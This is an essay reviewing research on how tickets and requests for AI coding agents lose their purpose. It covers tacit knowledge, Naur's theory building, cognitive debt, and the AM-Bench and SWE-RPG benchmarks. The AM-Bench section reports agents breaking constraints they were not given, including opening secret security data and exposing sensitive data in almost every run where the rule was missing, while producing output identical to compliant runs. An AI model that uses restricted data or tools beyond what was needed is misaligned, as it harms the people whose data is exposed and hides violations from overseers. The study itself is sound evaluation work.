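Three developers rated each of 1,699 issues from 0 (well specified) to 3 (almost impossible to understand without more information). A 2 meant the issue was so vague that it was unclear what a successful solution would look like. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings and counted an issue as underspecified if that rating was 2 or 3. This deliberately cautious rule flagged 38.3% of the issues. A single rater was enough to flag an issue, so the share would have been lower under a majority vote.

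The raters also flagged 61.1% of the issues for having tests that might reject valid solutions. Some of these flags reflect missing information in the issue, since a test can require a particular function name or error message that the issue never mentions.

OpenAI removed the flagged issues and published 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding agents. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect comparisons between models, but not what the raters said about the text of the issues, which people had written for other people.

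For *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used the raters' written explanations to sort the information missing from 112 issues, all with a score of 2 or more, into six categories. An issue could have several gaps. Two of the researchers independently coded the first 30 issues, settled their differences, and coded the rest in batches. They then tried the categories on 50 more issues and needed no new categories.

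| Missing information | Share of the 112 issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | 65% or 33% | The message the program gave when it failed |
| Expected behavior | 33% or 65% | The correct return value |
| Implementation details | 37% | Whether to change existing code or start afresh |
| External references | 15% | The contents of a linked page |
| Steps to reproduce | 12% | The command that triggers the bug |
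| Version or environment | 3% | Which release of a library has the bug |

The first two rows each have two figures because the paper contradicts itself. Its table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behavior, but its discussion reverses them in two places. The five sample annotations in the appendix don't settle which version is correct, since four list expected behavior as missing and three list error information.

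The discrepancy affects how much of the missing information is plain fact. A stack trace records what happened, while expected behavior is closer to what the author wants. Even so, the examples of expected behavior are mostly specification details, such as an output format, and none of the six categories covers the reason for the request. When experienced developers explained why they were unsure how to solve an issue, they mostly asked for facts and precise instructions.

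One rater's note concerns a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Deleting a record while keeping its "parents" did not preserve all the relationships it should have, including those to "parents of parents, and so on." The rater objected that the bug report left out which relationships were lost, a failing case, and how far up the chain the fix should go. Knowing why somebody wanted to keep these relationships might have helped settle the scope of the fix, but it would not have supplied a failing case.

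This evidence is biased, however, because OpenAI asked the raters whether a solution was clearly specified, which gave them little reason to mention a missing purpose. Many of the issues are also bugs, and the purpose of fixing a bug is usually obvious. Much of what people leave out of technical requests does seem to be plain fact, but this may not hold for new features or work outside software, where the right result depends more on what someone is trying to achieve.

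Agents also do worse when a request leaves out plain facts. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed selected kinds of information from clear issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information had the strongest association with success, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped too much to rank the kinds of information firmly. An agent can sometimes recover such facts by running the program and watching it fail.

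### What developers add before they ask a model

Developers who work with language models already fill many of these gaps by hand. For *From Requirements to Code* (2025), Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang interviewed 18 practitioners from 14 companies between November 2024 and February 2025. Several had given a model a requirement as written and discarded the resulting code. One had asked for a command interface for a measuring instrument, directly from a list of requirements, and said such attempts had never produced anything ready to use.

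The practitioners first split the requirement into programming tasks and decided how each should work. They then added the information the model needed to write code that fit the existing system. Ten of the 18 mentioned programming languages and libraries, seven mentioned business rules or algorithms, and five mentioned tests. Four mentioned data formats and the interfaces between components, and four the infrastructure the software would run on. One product owner explained that "cloud-native" had a specific meaning at their company, covering how an application should look and which systems it should run on, and that no model would have that definition.

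These additions are mostly design decisions and constraints. Ullrich and colleagues' summary of what goes into a good prompt has no separate entry for the goal behind the requirement. The developer kept the goal in mind while splitting the work and checking the code, and gave the model the part they had already worked out. If an agent takes the ticket directly, this work may not get done.

Most of the 18 practitioners interviewed were pasting material into a chat window, whereas current agents can read a project's languages, libraries and interfaces from the code. Agents are less likely to find a company's own meaning for "cloud-native" in the code unless someone has documented it. None of the practitioners saved their prompts for later reference, so a developer might spend twenty minutes supplying everything a ticket lacked, get good code, and leave the ticket as incomplete as before for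 the next person.

### Why leaving things out can be rational

*A study on reported under-documented non-functional requirements* (Scott, Robiolo and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the 2018 NaPiRE data, concludes that organizations should spend more effort on documenting important qualities and that this effort will be worthwhile. This is close to recommending better tickets, but it depends on the assumption that a gap between what people value and what they document creates work the team will have to do later.

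Writing more down also has drawbacks. A developer told Ullrich and colleagues that a sufficiently specific prompt would give the right result, "but then I don't need the AI either". Wiesweg and colleagues warn that too much requirements work leads to high costs and frustrated developers. Robiolo and colleagues also found that 15% of respondents documented security requirements without rating security as particularly important to their project.

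Economists and legal scholars have studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, and real contracts almost never do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons and apply them to the instructions people give AI systems. People can't foresee every situation, and it takes time to think through the ones they can foresee and draft terms for them. Some terms are hard to put into words, and others would be useless because nobody could verify whether the other party had kept them. The parties may also leave a point open on purpose, expecting to settle it when they know more.

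Even a contract that looks complete relies on unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, yet both parties would expect these to matter.

The trade-off for a single line in a ticket can be written as a simple inequality. This is a simplification of the theory, with invented numbers. It is worth adding the line if

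c < p × q × L

where c is the cost of writing it, p is the chance that the situation it covers will arise, q is the chance that the worker will then get it wrong without the line, and L is the cost of the mistake.

Suppose a planner could prevent a mistake by adding a line to a ticket. The line takes three minutes to write, the situation it covers arises once in 20 tickets, and the mistake wastes four hours. If an experienced colleague would get it wrong one time in ten, the line saves only 1.2 minutes on average, so the planner is right to leave it out. If another worker would get it wrong half the time, the line saves six minutes and the planner should write it. The planner breaks even when the worker would get it wrong one time in four. A short ticket can therefore be sensible for one worker and too short for another doing the same task.

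q stays low among colleagues because they share norms, so they often guess correctly what the requester would want, and because they can ask when they are unsure. If both conditions hold, writing everything down takes more effort than it saves.

It may also be better to leave out some requirements that are easy to state and check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving. The theory concerns incentives, so it applies to agents only as far as they optimize for the criteria they are given. If such an agent neglects everything the criteria don't measure, adding another precise condition about loading times could make the courier page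 worse.

### Which of these conditions an agent meets

An agent shares only some of the norms of the person who writes a request. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the problem with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot has learned to move boxes across an empty room and earns a reward only for moving them. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, knowing that people value vases and that breaking one could bring a fine, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

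Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 about systems that had little information beyond their reward. A current language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can easily infer that the owner would prefer the vase intact. It is much better able than the robot to supply the general norms that a ticket leaves out, which is a strong reason to think that many omissions do no harm.

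General norms don't settle every case, because the right action can depend on local facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and time is short, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. An agent working for the shop would probably guess that customers want readable statuses. It is less likely to guess the shop's rule about delivery addresses, which came from one customer's complaint. The agent shares norms about what most people would want, but not those peculiar to one organization unless it can find a record of them.

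Whether an agent asks clarifying questions depends mainly on how people set it up. Language models can write such questions, but *Ask or Assume*, a study of coding agents, describes current agents as largely optimized to work without interruption. The harness may also leave no room for questions, as in the high-trust Symphony setup, where a request for human input counts as a failure.

An agent's questions help only if someone can answer them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had models question a simulated user, which was another model that could read the complete version of each issue. GPT-5 asked roughly five questions per issue, and the complete issue contained the answers to only 37% of them. Many of the others were about a program's internal workings, which an ordinary person reporting an issue would not know. The researchers then trained a small model to ask only for information that people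 could observe and that would help with the fix. It asked three questions per issue, and the agent that received the answers did about as well as it did with the answers to GPT-5's five.

Questions about purpose may also go to the wrong person. A bug reporter usually knows what they were trying to do when the program failed, but the person who entered a task in a tracker may not know why the organization wanted it. Developers created more than half of the tasks at VX Company, and product owners created almost none. An agent that asked a task's author about its purpose would usually be asking someone who had learned it secondhand.

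## Knowledge that is hard to put in a ticket

A support manager at the shop can read a draft message to customers and tell at once that it will bring in more phone calls. If the developer asks what is wrong, the manager may only be able to say that it sounds off. This is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not stated, and sometimes cannot state. If good work depends on such knowledge, a ticket might leave out part of the purpose no matter how long its author works on it. The philosophers and sociologists who developed the idea made several different claims, some of which support this conclusion much better than others.

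### Ryle's chess player and Polanyi's cyclist

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) imagines a clever chess player who shares every rule and tactical maxim they can think of with a stupid opponent. The opponent memorizes them all but may still play badly, because they don't see which maxim fits the position on the board or how to follow it.

Ryle argues that another rule, about when to use the maxims, would not help the opponent because it starts a regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks intelligently about a rule for it. Thinking about a rule is also an act, so it would need intelligent thought about a further rule, and so on, and nobody could ever start. Ryle compares this to a world where no one can get a loan because no one has any money. People must therefore be able to do some things well without first consulting a stated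 rule.

Acceptance criteria have the same problem, because no ticket can include everything a worker needs to apply it. If the courier task requires a status that customers can understand, the worker has to judge which statuses qualify. The planner can add a rule against courier jargon, but then the worker has to judge whether "held at hub" is jargon.

Ryle grants that one can always, in principle, state the reasons for a skilled person's actions. But his argument shows that instructions need a competent reader. An agent is reading competently when it changes "held at hub" to "waiting at your local depot" without being told to.

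Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, went further in *The Tacit Dimension*, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing how, or with a wrong idea of how. Polanyi argues that we rely on many small details while attending to the whole they make up, and that if we turn our full attention to the details, the performance fails. Researchers can identify some of a cyclist's movements, but a learner told about them still has to discover how to coordinate them.

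Recognition is also hard to put into words. Almost any description of a face fits millions of people, yet we can pick out a friend at a glance. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

These cases suggest that people may be able to convey knowledge they can't put in a ticket by judging examples of the work. The support manager can't define a good message but can reject a bad one, so a few accepted and rejected drafts would teach a worker more than the word "reassuring" in the criteria. This depends on what the overseer gets to see. The video that OpenAI's agents attach to their work gives a designer something to recognize, as the film did for Fuchs, but the changed lines of code may not.

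### Three kinds of tacit knowledge on a ticket

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge people could describe if somebody made the effort. Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that someone else needs to be told. The shop's rule about delivery addresses is an example. Everyone in the office knows it, so nobody thinks to add it to the courier task, although one sentence would fix the omission.

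The fix can be harder when a ticket's author doesn't know that there is anything to tell. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to a case Collins studied in the early 1970s, when scientists were trying to build a new type of laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a capacitor the size of a car battery on the bench, and their lasers failed. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, so it had low inductance and resisted sudden changes in current less. A newcomer could copy the frame without anyone in the group understanding inductance, and only later did scientists describe the difference in those terms.

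Like those groups, a planner may follow a habit that works without realizing it is a choice. Better writing can fix relational gaps one at a time, as people notice them, but Collins and Thorne point out that new knowledge of this kind keeps appearing as work goes on.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people can make this explicit too, at least in principle. Such knowledge seldom matters to a software ticket, but suppose one of the shop's packers can tell by lifting a box that an item is missing. A ticket for software that catches incomplete parcels can't convey how the box feels, but it can specify a scale and a tolerance in grams, so the planner needs a measurement more than a better description.

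Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working there. Collins says we cannot make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". A martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but the community decides which moves are right, and this would not be one of them. He also says a machine could do much of a master baker's work, but could not judge how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

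Staff at the shop use this kind of knowledge when they tell a customer that a parcel is late. They might joke about late socks but not about a late funeral wreath, and after a bad December they might stop joking altogether. Better written guidance, such as a style guide, would close only part of this gap, because experienced staff would keep meeting cases that it doesn't cover and would usually agree on how to handle them.

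According to Collins, the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel alike to someone who lacks them because people learn each kind by spending time with those who have it. So a planner who finds something hard to convey can't assume that it is impossible to put into words, since it may be a fact that nobody has thought to mention.

### Agreement that nobody has checked

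Requirements researchers call the knowledge a team has in common its shared understanding. It is explicit if people have written it down, or said it aloud and remembered it, and implicit otherwise. Either form can be false, meaning that people believe they agree when they don't.

Suppose the shop's support manager uses "delivered" to mean that the customer has the parcel, while its developer uses it to mean that the courier has scanned the parcel at its last stop, which may be a locker two miles away. If they had written down a definition, one of them could have objected to it. Because they only assume they agree, they don't notice the mistake until customers phone about parcels that the page lists as delivered, and then the team has to redo the work.

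Checking that people agree on what a term means matters most where a mistake would have serious consequences, but many teams never decide where that is. If people disagree about what "delivered" means without noticing, and the word appears in a ticket, the agent has to choose a meaning to write the code.

### Naur and the compiler that changed hands

The computer scientist Peter Naur applied Ryle's ideas to software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and documents are secondary. He used "theory" in Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory of an activity can do it intelligently and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

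Naur lists three things that the holder of a program's theory can do, which the following examples from the shop illustrate:

- **Relate the program to the world.** The developer knows that the "hold" flag in the code stands for a shelf in the warehouse where staff put damaged parcels, and knows which of the shop's activities the program ignores.
- **Justify each part.** The developer can say why the order page shows only half of the postcode.
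- **Respond well to a request for change.** When the shop decides to let people who receive gifts track their parcels, the developer sees that this resembles the page for couriers, which already hides the price.

Naur puts the most emphasis on the programmer's ability to handle changes. A programmer can usually make a change in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some fit the existing design, while others are patches that make the next change harder. To choose well, the programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur claims that nobody can reduce this to rules, because we have no criteria for such similarities, just as we have none for similarities between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.

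His main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One team, group A, had written a good compiler for one programming language. Group B wanted to build a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under their contract, group A supplied the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

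Group B designed its extensions and sent them to group A for review. In several major cases, group B did not use facilities that were built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

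Naur concludes that re-establishing a program's theory from documents alone is strictly impossible. He says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He suggests that a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh. New programmers can learn an existing theory only by working closely with people who have it.

The case does not fully support so strong a claim. The facilities that group B overlooked were in the documents, so group A had recorded the relevant facts. Group B resembles Ryle's chess player, who knows every maxim but doesn't see which one applies. More documentation might not have helped, but a more capable reader, or one with more time, might have seen how to use what was there. Naur's evidence also consists of a few experiences, his own or those of people he knew, with no comparison group. He accepts that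 a new team may revive a program, though with great difficulty and with a theory that differs from the original and may not match the code in places. That new theory might still be good enough for the next ticket.

Group A's review is the more useful example for an organization that relies on tickets. Group A had the theory, so its members could spot a bad design before group B built it, when the written material had failed to prevent it. The compiler decayed after group A stopped reviewing the changes.

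### Lost understanding and missing reasons

When an agent writes a program from tickets, there may never be a group of developers who understand how it works. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, argues that developers who write code themselves have to form at least a partial picture of how it works, but they can accept an agent's code without forming one. The paper adds cognitive debt and intent debt to the older idea of technical debt, which is the extra work that careless code causes later.

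| Debt | Where it lies | What is missing | What becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Sound structure | Changing the system |
| Cognitive | In people | A shared understanding of how the system works | Predicting what a change will do |
| Intent | In documents, tests and other records | Written goals, constraints and reasons | Knowing what the system is for |

Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. They built a product quickly, and by week eight even simple changes were breaking it in unexpected places. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. They also had not written down their reasons, so they had accumulated both of the new debts.

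Cognitive debt and intent debt don't always go together. A practitioner asked Storey how a project could have high intent debt if everyone on it already knew what they were doing and why. In *The Missing Stop Sign*, Storey replies by describing unmarked intersections in rural Ireland, where local drivers know who has the right of way and all goes well until someone arrives from out of town. A young company can have low cognitive debt because its founders talk all day, but high intent debt because they write nothing down. Storey suggests that each new session with an AI agent at such a company may be like another driver from out of town.

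A company might instead have careful records of every decision but no current employee who has read them. An agent that searches those records could then have more information about the system's purpose than the person who approves its work. Writing down reasons reduces intent debt, but it reduces cognitive debt only if people read and understand them. Storey warns that teams that have AI write their explanations may appear to understand a system when they don't.

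Much intent debt is what Collins calls relational, since people could have recorded the goals and constraints. Cognitive debt is closer to the loss of a theory in Naur's sense, and the practices Storey recommends for it mostly involve people explaining the system to one another.

This is a framework for thinking about the problem, and Storey's article doesn't measure either debt. It lists warning signs, such as changes with surprising results and newcomers who take a long time to become useful. A review in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes the research as growing rapidly but fragmented, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies have examined whether people understand particular pieces of software. Researchers also use "cognitive debt" to mean the reduced mental effort of individuals who work with AI, as in a study that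 recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those results don't show whether a team has lost its understanding of a system.

Some practitioners object that teams with clear specifications, strict reviews and good tests wouldn't have this problem. Storey agrees in principle but says AI makes code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams may fall behind. Others doubt that the reasons matter much. They argue that a team can reconstruct what it needs when it needs it, and that managers have always relied on staff whose work they didn't understand in detail. Storey treats these questions as unsettled.

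### The argument that tickets must lose the purpose

None of these writers argues that tickets for agents are bound to lose the purpose of the work, but their ideas can easily suggest it:

1. Doing a ticket well depends on tacit knowledge.
2. A ticket carries only explicit knowledge.
3. The agent has no other source for the knowledge it needs.
4. Therefore the agent's work will miss part of the purpose.

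The first premise is true of every ticket in a weak sense. Polanyi held that all explicit statements depend on tacit understanding, so even reading a ticket's title takes some, but any competent reader of English has that much. The argument's conclusion follows only if the work depends on tacit knowledge of what these particular people want. A message to a customer whose parcel is late does depend on such knowledge, but a typical bug report depends on it much less because it mostly needs plain facts.

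The second premise is close to true by definition, but it understates what a ticket can convey. A planner can attach a sketch, a rejected draft or a link to a page that customers liked, and a reader with the right background will learn more from these than the planner could have put into words. Relational knowledge also becomes explicit once somebody writes it down. The premise is therefore a permanent limit only for knowledge that nobody can state, and the shop's address rule shows that some of what tickets lack can be stated.

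The third premise is false for current agents, which learn general norms in training and can often search an organization's code and records. The main disagreement is about how much this helps them, a question Collins has written about directly.

### What an agent can learn without being told

The AI systems that Collins criticized for decades followed rules that programmers had drawn from interviews with experts, so they lacked whatever the experts could not put into words. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models differ because they learn from what people have written, which he considers much closer to how humans learn from their societies. His own research on expertise supports this view. He and his colleagues argue that thorough immersion in a group's language can give an outsider an understanding that tests cannot distinguish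 from a member's, even without practical experience.

Collins still denies that learning from the internet amounts to joining a society. He sees a society as groups within groups, each with its own tacit knowledge, and thinks people are wrong to equate the internet with the sum of human knowledge. A model may have learned how online shops in general talk to customers, but the staff of one shop are a much smaller group, and most of what they tell one another never reaches the internet.

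Collins and Thorne illustrate the difference with a paper by a university physicist who attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Collins had sent it to specialists in the field, who chose not to pursue it, although one called it professionally done. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognized the style and themes of fringe physics. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgments through years of conversation, mostly spoken, in small groups of experts. Language models don't learn this way, partly because they aren't included in those conversations.

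This objection is more about what models have access to than what they are able to do. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. They can also imagine a model placed in a community of physicists gaining understanding from what people said, though they think it would still lack a physicist's broader training. They count emails and text messages between colleagues who already know one another as a continuation of conversation. By that standard, an agent that can search three years of the support team's messages has some of the material they say models lack. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up to Collins's paper, likewise attributes the failures it classifies mainly to the models' sources of information.

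Code is another source. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics argues against Naur that a program partly transmits its own theory, through traces that a reader can follow. On this view, a language model starts without a theory of the program, so it tends to extend the program in odd ways, but it is "rather inhumanly good" at following the traces. Group B overlooked facilities described in documents it had been given, whereas an agent can search every file for something similar before it writes a line. The agent still has to recognize what counts as similar, and Naur said no rule could capture that step.

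Traces record what people did, and an agent may need to know what they were trying to do. Suppose nine pages of the shop's site show order details. Six hide the delivery address, and three older ones display it. An agent building a tenth page could reasonably follow the majority. Now suppose the ticket is for a tracking link that customers can send to a neighbor who will take in the parcel. The neighbor needs to know which house the parcel is for. Whether the rule against showing the address allows this depends on the complaint that led to the rule, which might have been about strangers guessing order numbers or about an abusive former partner. The code would look the same in either case. Storey says more generally that nobody can recover rejected alternatives and unstated assumptions from code, however carefully they inspect it.

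General knowledge may also override local knowledge. Collins and Thorne describe "overshadowing", in which one answer is so common in what a model has read that the model misses a small change in the question that makes that answer wrong. An agent might similarly follow the usual practice for online shops where this shop has a reason to differ. Their paper was accepted in February 2026 and so tested earlier models than those now in use, so whether current agents do this still needs to be checked. Benchmarks that hide requirements in a project's files can check it better than an argument about knowledge can.

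### A narrower argument

The work may still turn out well even if the agent lacks some tacit knowledge. The agent may guess correctly, or an overseer who has the knowledge may reject the first attempt, as group A did. The missing knowledge harms the result only if the agent guesses wrong and nobody corrects it later. Cognitive debt makes correction less likely, because an overseer who no longer understands the system can't catch what the agent missed.

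The remaining argument applies to particular tickets. An agent is likely to miss part of the intent when the right result depends on knowledge peculiar to one organization, nothing the agent consults contains that knowledge, and nobody who has it checks the result closely enough to notice. This can happen even when the knowledge is easy to put into words. The reason for the address rule would fit in a sentence, but if only two employees remember it and it isn't written down, an agent that isn't told to ask them has no better access to it than to the feel of a packer's box.

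A person on their first day might build the neighbor's link just as badly. But that person will overhear things at lunch, be corrected, and remember the correction months later. An agent that starts a new session for each ticket keeps only what somebody, or the agent itself, has saved where a later session will look. If the address rule isn't saved, the overseer who explained it on Monday will have to explain it again on Thursday, or notice that it is missing.

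## What AI agents do when a ticket has gaps

An agent that finds a gap in its ticket can infer the missing piece from the code, the records or its general knowledge, or it can ask somebody. It can also guess, which means picking one possibility without evidence that settles it. For example, the shop's courier-status task doesn't cover what the page should show when the courier's system is down. The agent is inferring if it finds the same outage message on four other pages and reuses it, but guessing if it makes up "Status unavailable", even though that message may be a good one.

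An overseer often can't tell an inference from a guess, because both appear as finished work. Researchers can tell the two apart more reliably by taking a task whose full requirements they know, removing some of the information, and watching what agents do. Several groups tried this in 2026, and their results depend heavily on what they removed.

### A missing goal and a missing rule

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 48 office and computing tasks, such as counting the lines in a file, totaling sales by region and setting folder permissions. Each task has a full version and six degraded ones, each with its goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models were DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6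 Sol, and GLM-5.3. OpenAI has newer models in its GPT-6 series.

A run counted as complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent broke none of the task's constraints. Both judgments were based on the full version, regardless of what the agent had been told.

| What was wrong with the request | Completed | Complied | Both | Agent asked a question |
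|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

In 80% of runs where the goal was missing, agents left the task unfinished and broke no rules. When the constraints were missing, agents finished about as often as they did with full information, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

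People usually notice a missing goal because they look for the result, don't find it, and go back to the ticket. A missing constraint can be harder to notice because it may not change the result. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve reports on a website's access logs, six with the constraints stated in full and six with ambiguous constraints. All twelve files were byte-for-byte identical, even though the agent failed the compliance check in five of the runs and, in at least one of those five, opened a packet of secret security data.

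The main effect of gaps in context was higher cost. Agents given ambiguous context used 69% more tokens, the units of text by which model companies usually charge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used some of these tokens to search through possible sources.

Most poor tickets have a vague goal rather than a missing one, which makes the problem easier to overlook. The researchers closely examined one pairing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, and found that 71.7% of runs never reached a final action when the goal was missing, compared with 26.1% when it was ambiguous. In 72.8% of the ambiguous runs they could check, the agent called tools that suited a different interpretation of the goal. An overseer would therefore have received a result more often when the goal was ambiguous, but would have had to notice that it was the wrong one.

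### Scoring agents on rules they never saw

The missing-constraint runs use the right standard for measuring lost intent, because the person who wants the work still wants the rule kept when the ticket omits it, and the shop's customers would still care what happened to their addresses. The runs look unfair as a test of the agents' conduct, since an agent can't knowingly follow a rule it hasn't been given.

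A more serious problem is that some requests did more than leave out a rule. In one example, the agent has to find three time slots for a customer meeting. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tools' descriptions warn that they expose private data and aren't needed. The missing-constraint version drops the prohibition and the warnings, and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before it finishes. An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests. The researchers' instructions for writing the degraded versions allow such invitations in other tasks too, so the 4.7% probably overstates the harm that leaving out rules alone would cause.

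The experiment also deliberately gave agents easy access to the restricted tools. If an organization blocked access to such tools, leaving the restriction out of a ticket would do much less harm. An organization that gives an agent the same access as a senior employee is closer to the experiment's conditions.

In the same runs, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data less often when the request stated the rule more clearly. On the 33 tasks that kept both kinds of restricted tool available in every version, it exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs when the request stated the rule in full, in 56 of 99 when the rule was ambiguous, and in 98 of 99 when it was missing.

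The 13.8% completion rate for missing goals needs a different correction, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that asked and waited counted as incomplete. Without its goal, the line-counting request includes where the file is and what to keep away from, but not what to do with the file, so asking is the sensible response. In the pairing that the researchers traced, the agent left 112 missing-goal runs unfinished without breaking a rule. It asked for information in 55 of them and simply stopped in the other 57.

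To see what answers might have been worth, Huang and colleagues made an estimate for each run:

estimated success = (1 − C) × S + C × F

S is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't. C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. Runs in which the agent asked nothing keep their original score, and runs in which it asked get F, the score they would typically have earned with full information.

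When the goal is missing from a ticket, the success rate is 12.5% if nobody answers the agent's questions and an estimated 36.6% if somebody does. When the constraints are missing, answers raise it only from zero to an estimated 3.2%, because agents asked a question in fewer than one run in twenty. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect. When the goal is ambiguous, answers raise the success rate from 25.0% to an estimated 31.6%. Success was therefore more common with an ambiguous goal than with a missing one when nobody replied, but it would have been less common with replies, because an agent is more likely to realize it needs a goal when it has none.

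The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one answer supplies everything missing from the request and that the agent then works as if it had that information from the start. It also leaves out any rules the agent broke before asking.

### Gaps in real requests

AM-Bench's gaps are artificial, so they can't show how much ordinary requests leave out. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) used the original text of 113 bug reports and 50 feature requests from 31 Python and Java projects. They tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), each with six models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3). Several of these models now have successors. On average the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks, meaning their code passed the project's tests for the change and broke nothing else. The best pairing, OpenCode with Kimi K3,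 resolved 49.7%.

To find out what the requests left implicit, the researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they need to know before they start coding, and sorted the answers into six categories. GPT-5.4 then compared each request with the repository and the change the project eventually merged, and drafted a question and answer for each important point the request had left open. Two researchers reviewed all the questions and answers, and the final set averaged 4.53 points per request.

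One request is to fix a bug in OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. The program reportedly strips spaces from the ends of values when importing a tab-separated file, even if the user has switched trimming off. The request doesn't specify whether the fix should also change how the program reads comma-separated files. According to the reference answer, it should not.

A model read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. For most pairings, agents failed most often at working out the requirements. These failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pairing, compared with 5.5% to 17.8% for planning and 7.4% to 37.4% for writing the code. The model's assignments matched people's in 46 of 50 sampled cases. Counting only the earliest error raises the share attributed to requirements, because a run in which the agent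 misread the request and then also wrote bad code counts only as a misreading.

Agents were best at recovering the intended behavior and its scope, and worst at recovering the structure of the code and the meaning of the data. Agents running in Codex covered about 42% of the points in each of the last two categories. Agents running in Claude Code did worst on structure, where they covered 54.2% of the points.

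The merged change records what one developer decided and a project accepted, so these points may not all be part of what the requester wanted. The OpenRefine point clearly is, because a person who reports a fault with tab-separated files would surely object if the fix damaged comma-separated ones. But if a point required new code to go in an existing helper file rather than a new one, the person who reported the bug might have no opinion about that and might never open the file.

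Of the six categories, those covering what the software should do and the rules of the field it serves account for an average of 1.81 of the 4.53 points. Those covering its technical surroundings, interfaces, structure and data account for the other 2.72. By this rough count, 60% of what the requests left implicit was about fitting the change into an existing program, and agents did worst on parts of that 60%. Agents therefore seem to have preserved the purpose of the requests better than the 31.5% figure indicates.

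The technical points still matter, because the maintainers of a project also want something from the work and have to live with the code. A convention about data formats is one of their constraints, even if the requester has never heard of it. An agent could have looked up many such conventions in the repository. Evidently, an agent that is generally good at reading code can still miss the convention that matters for a particular change.

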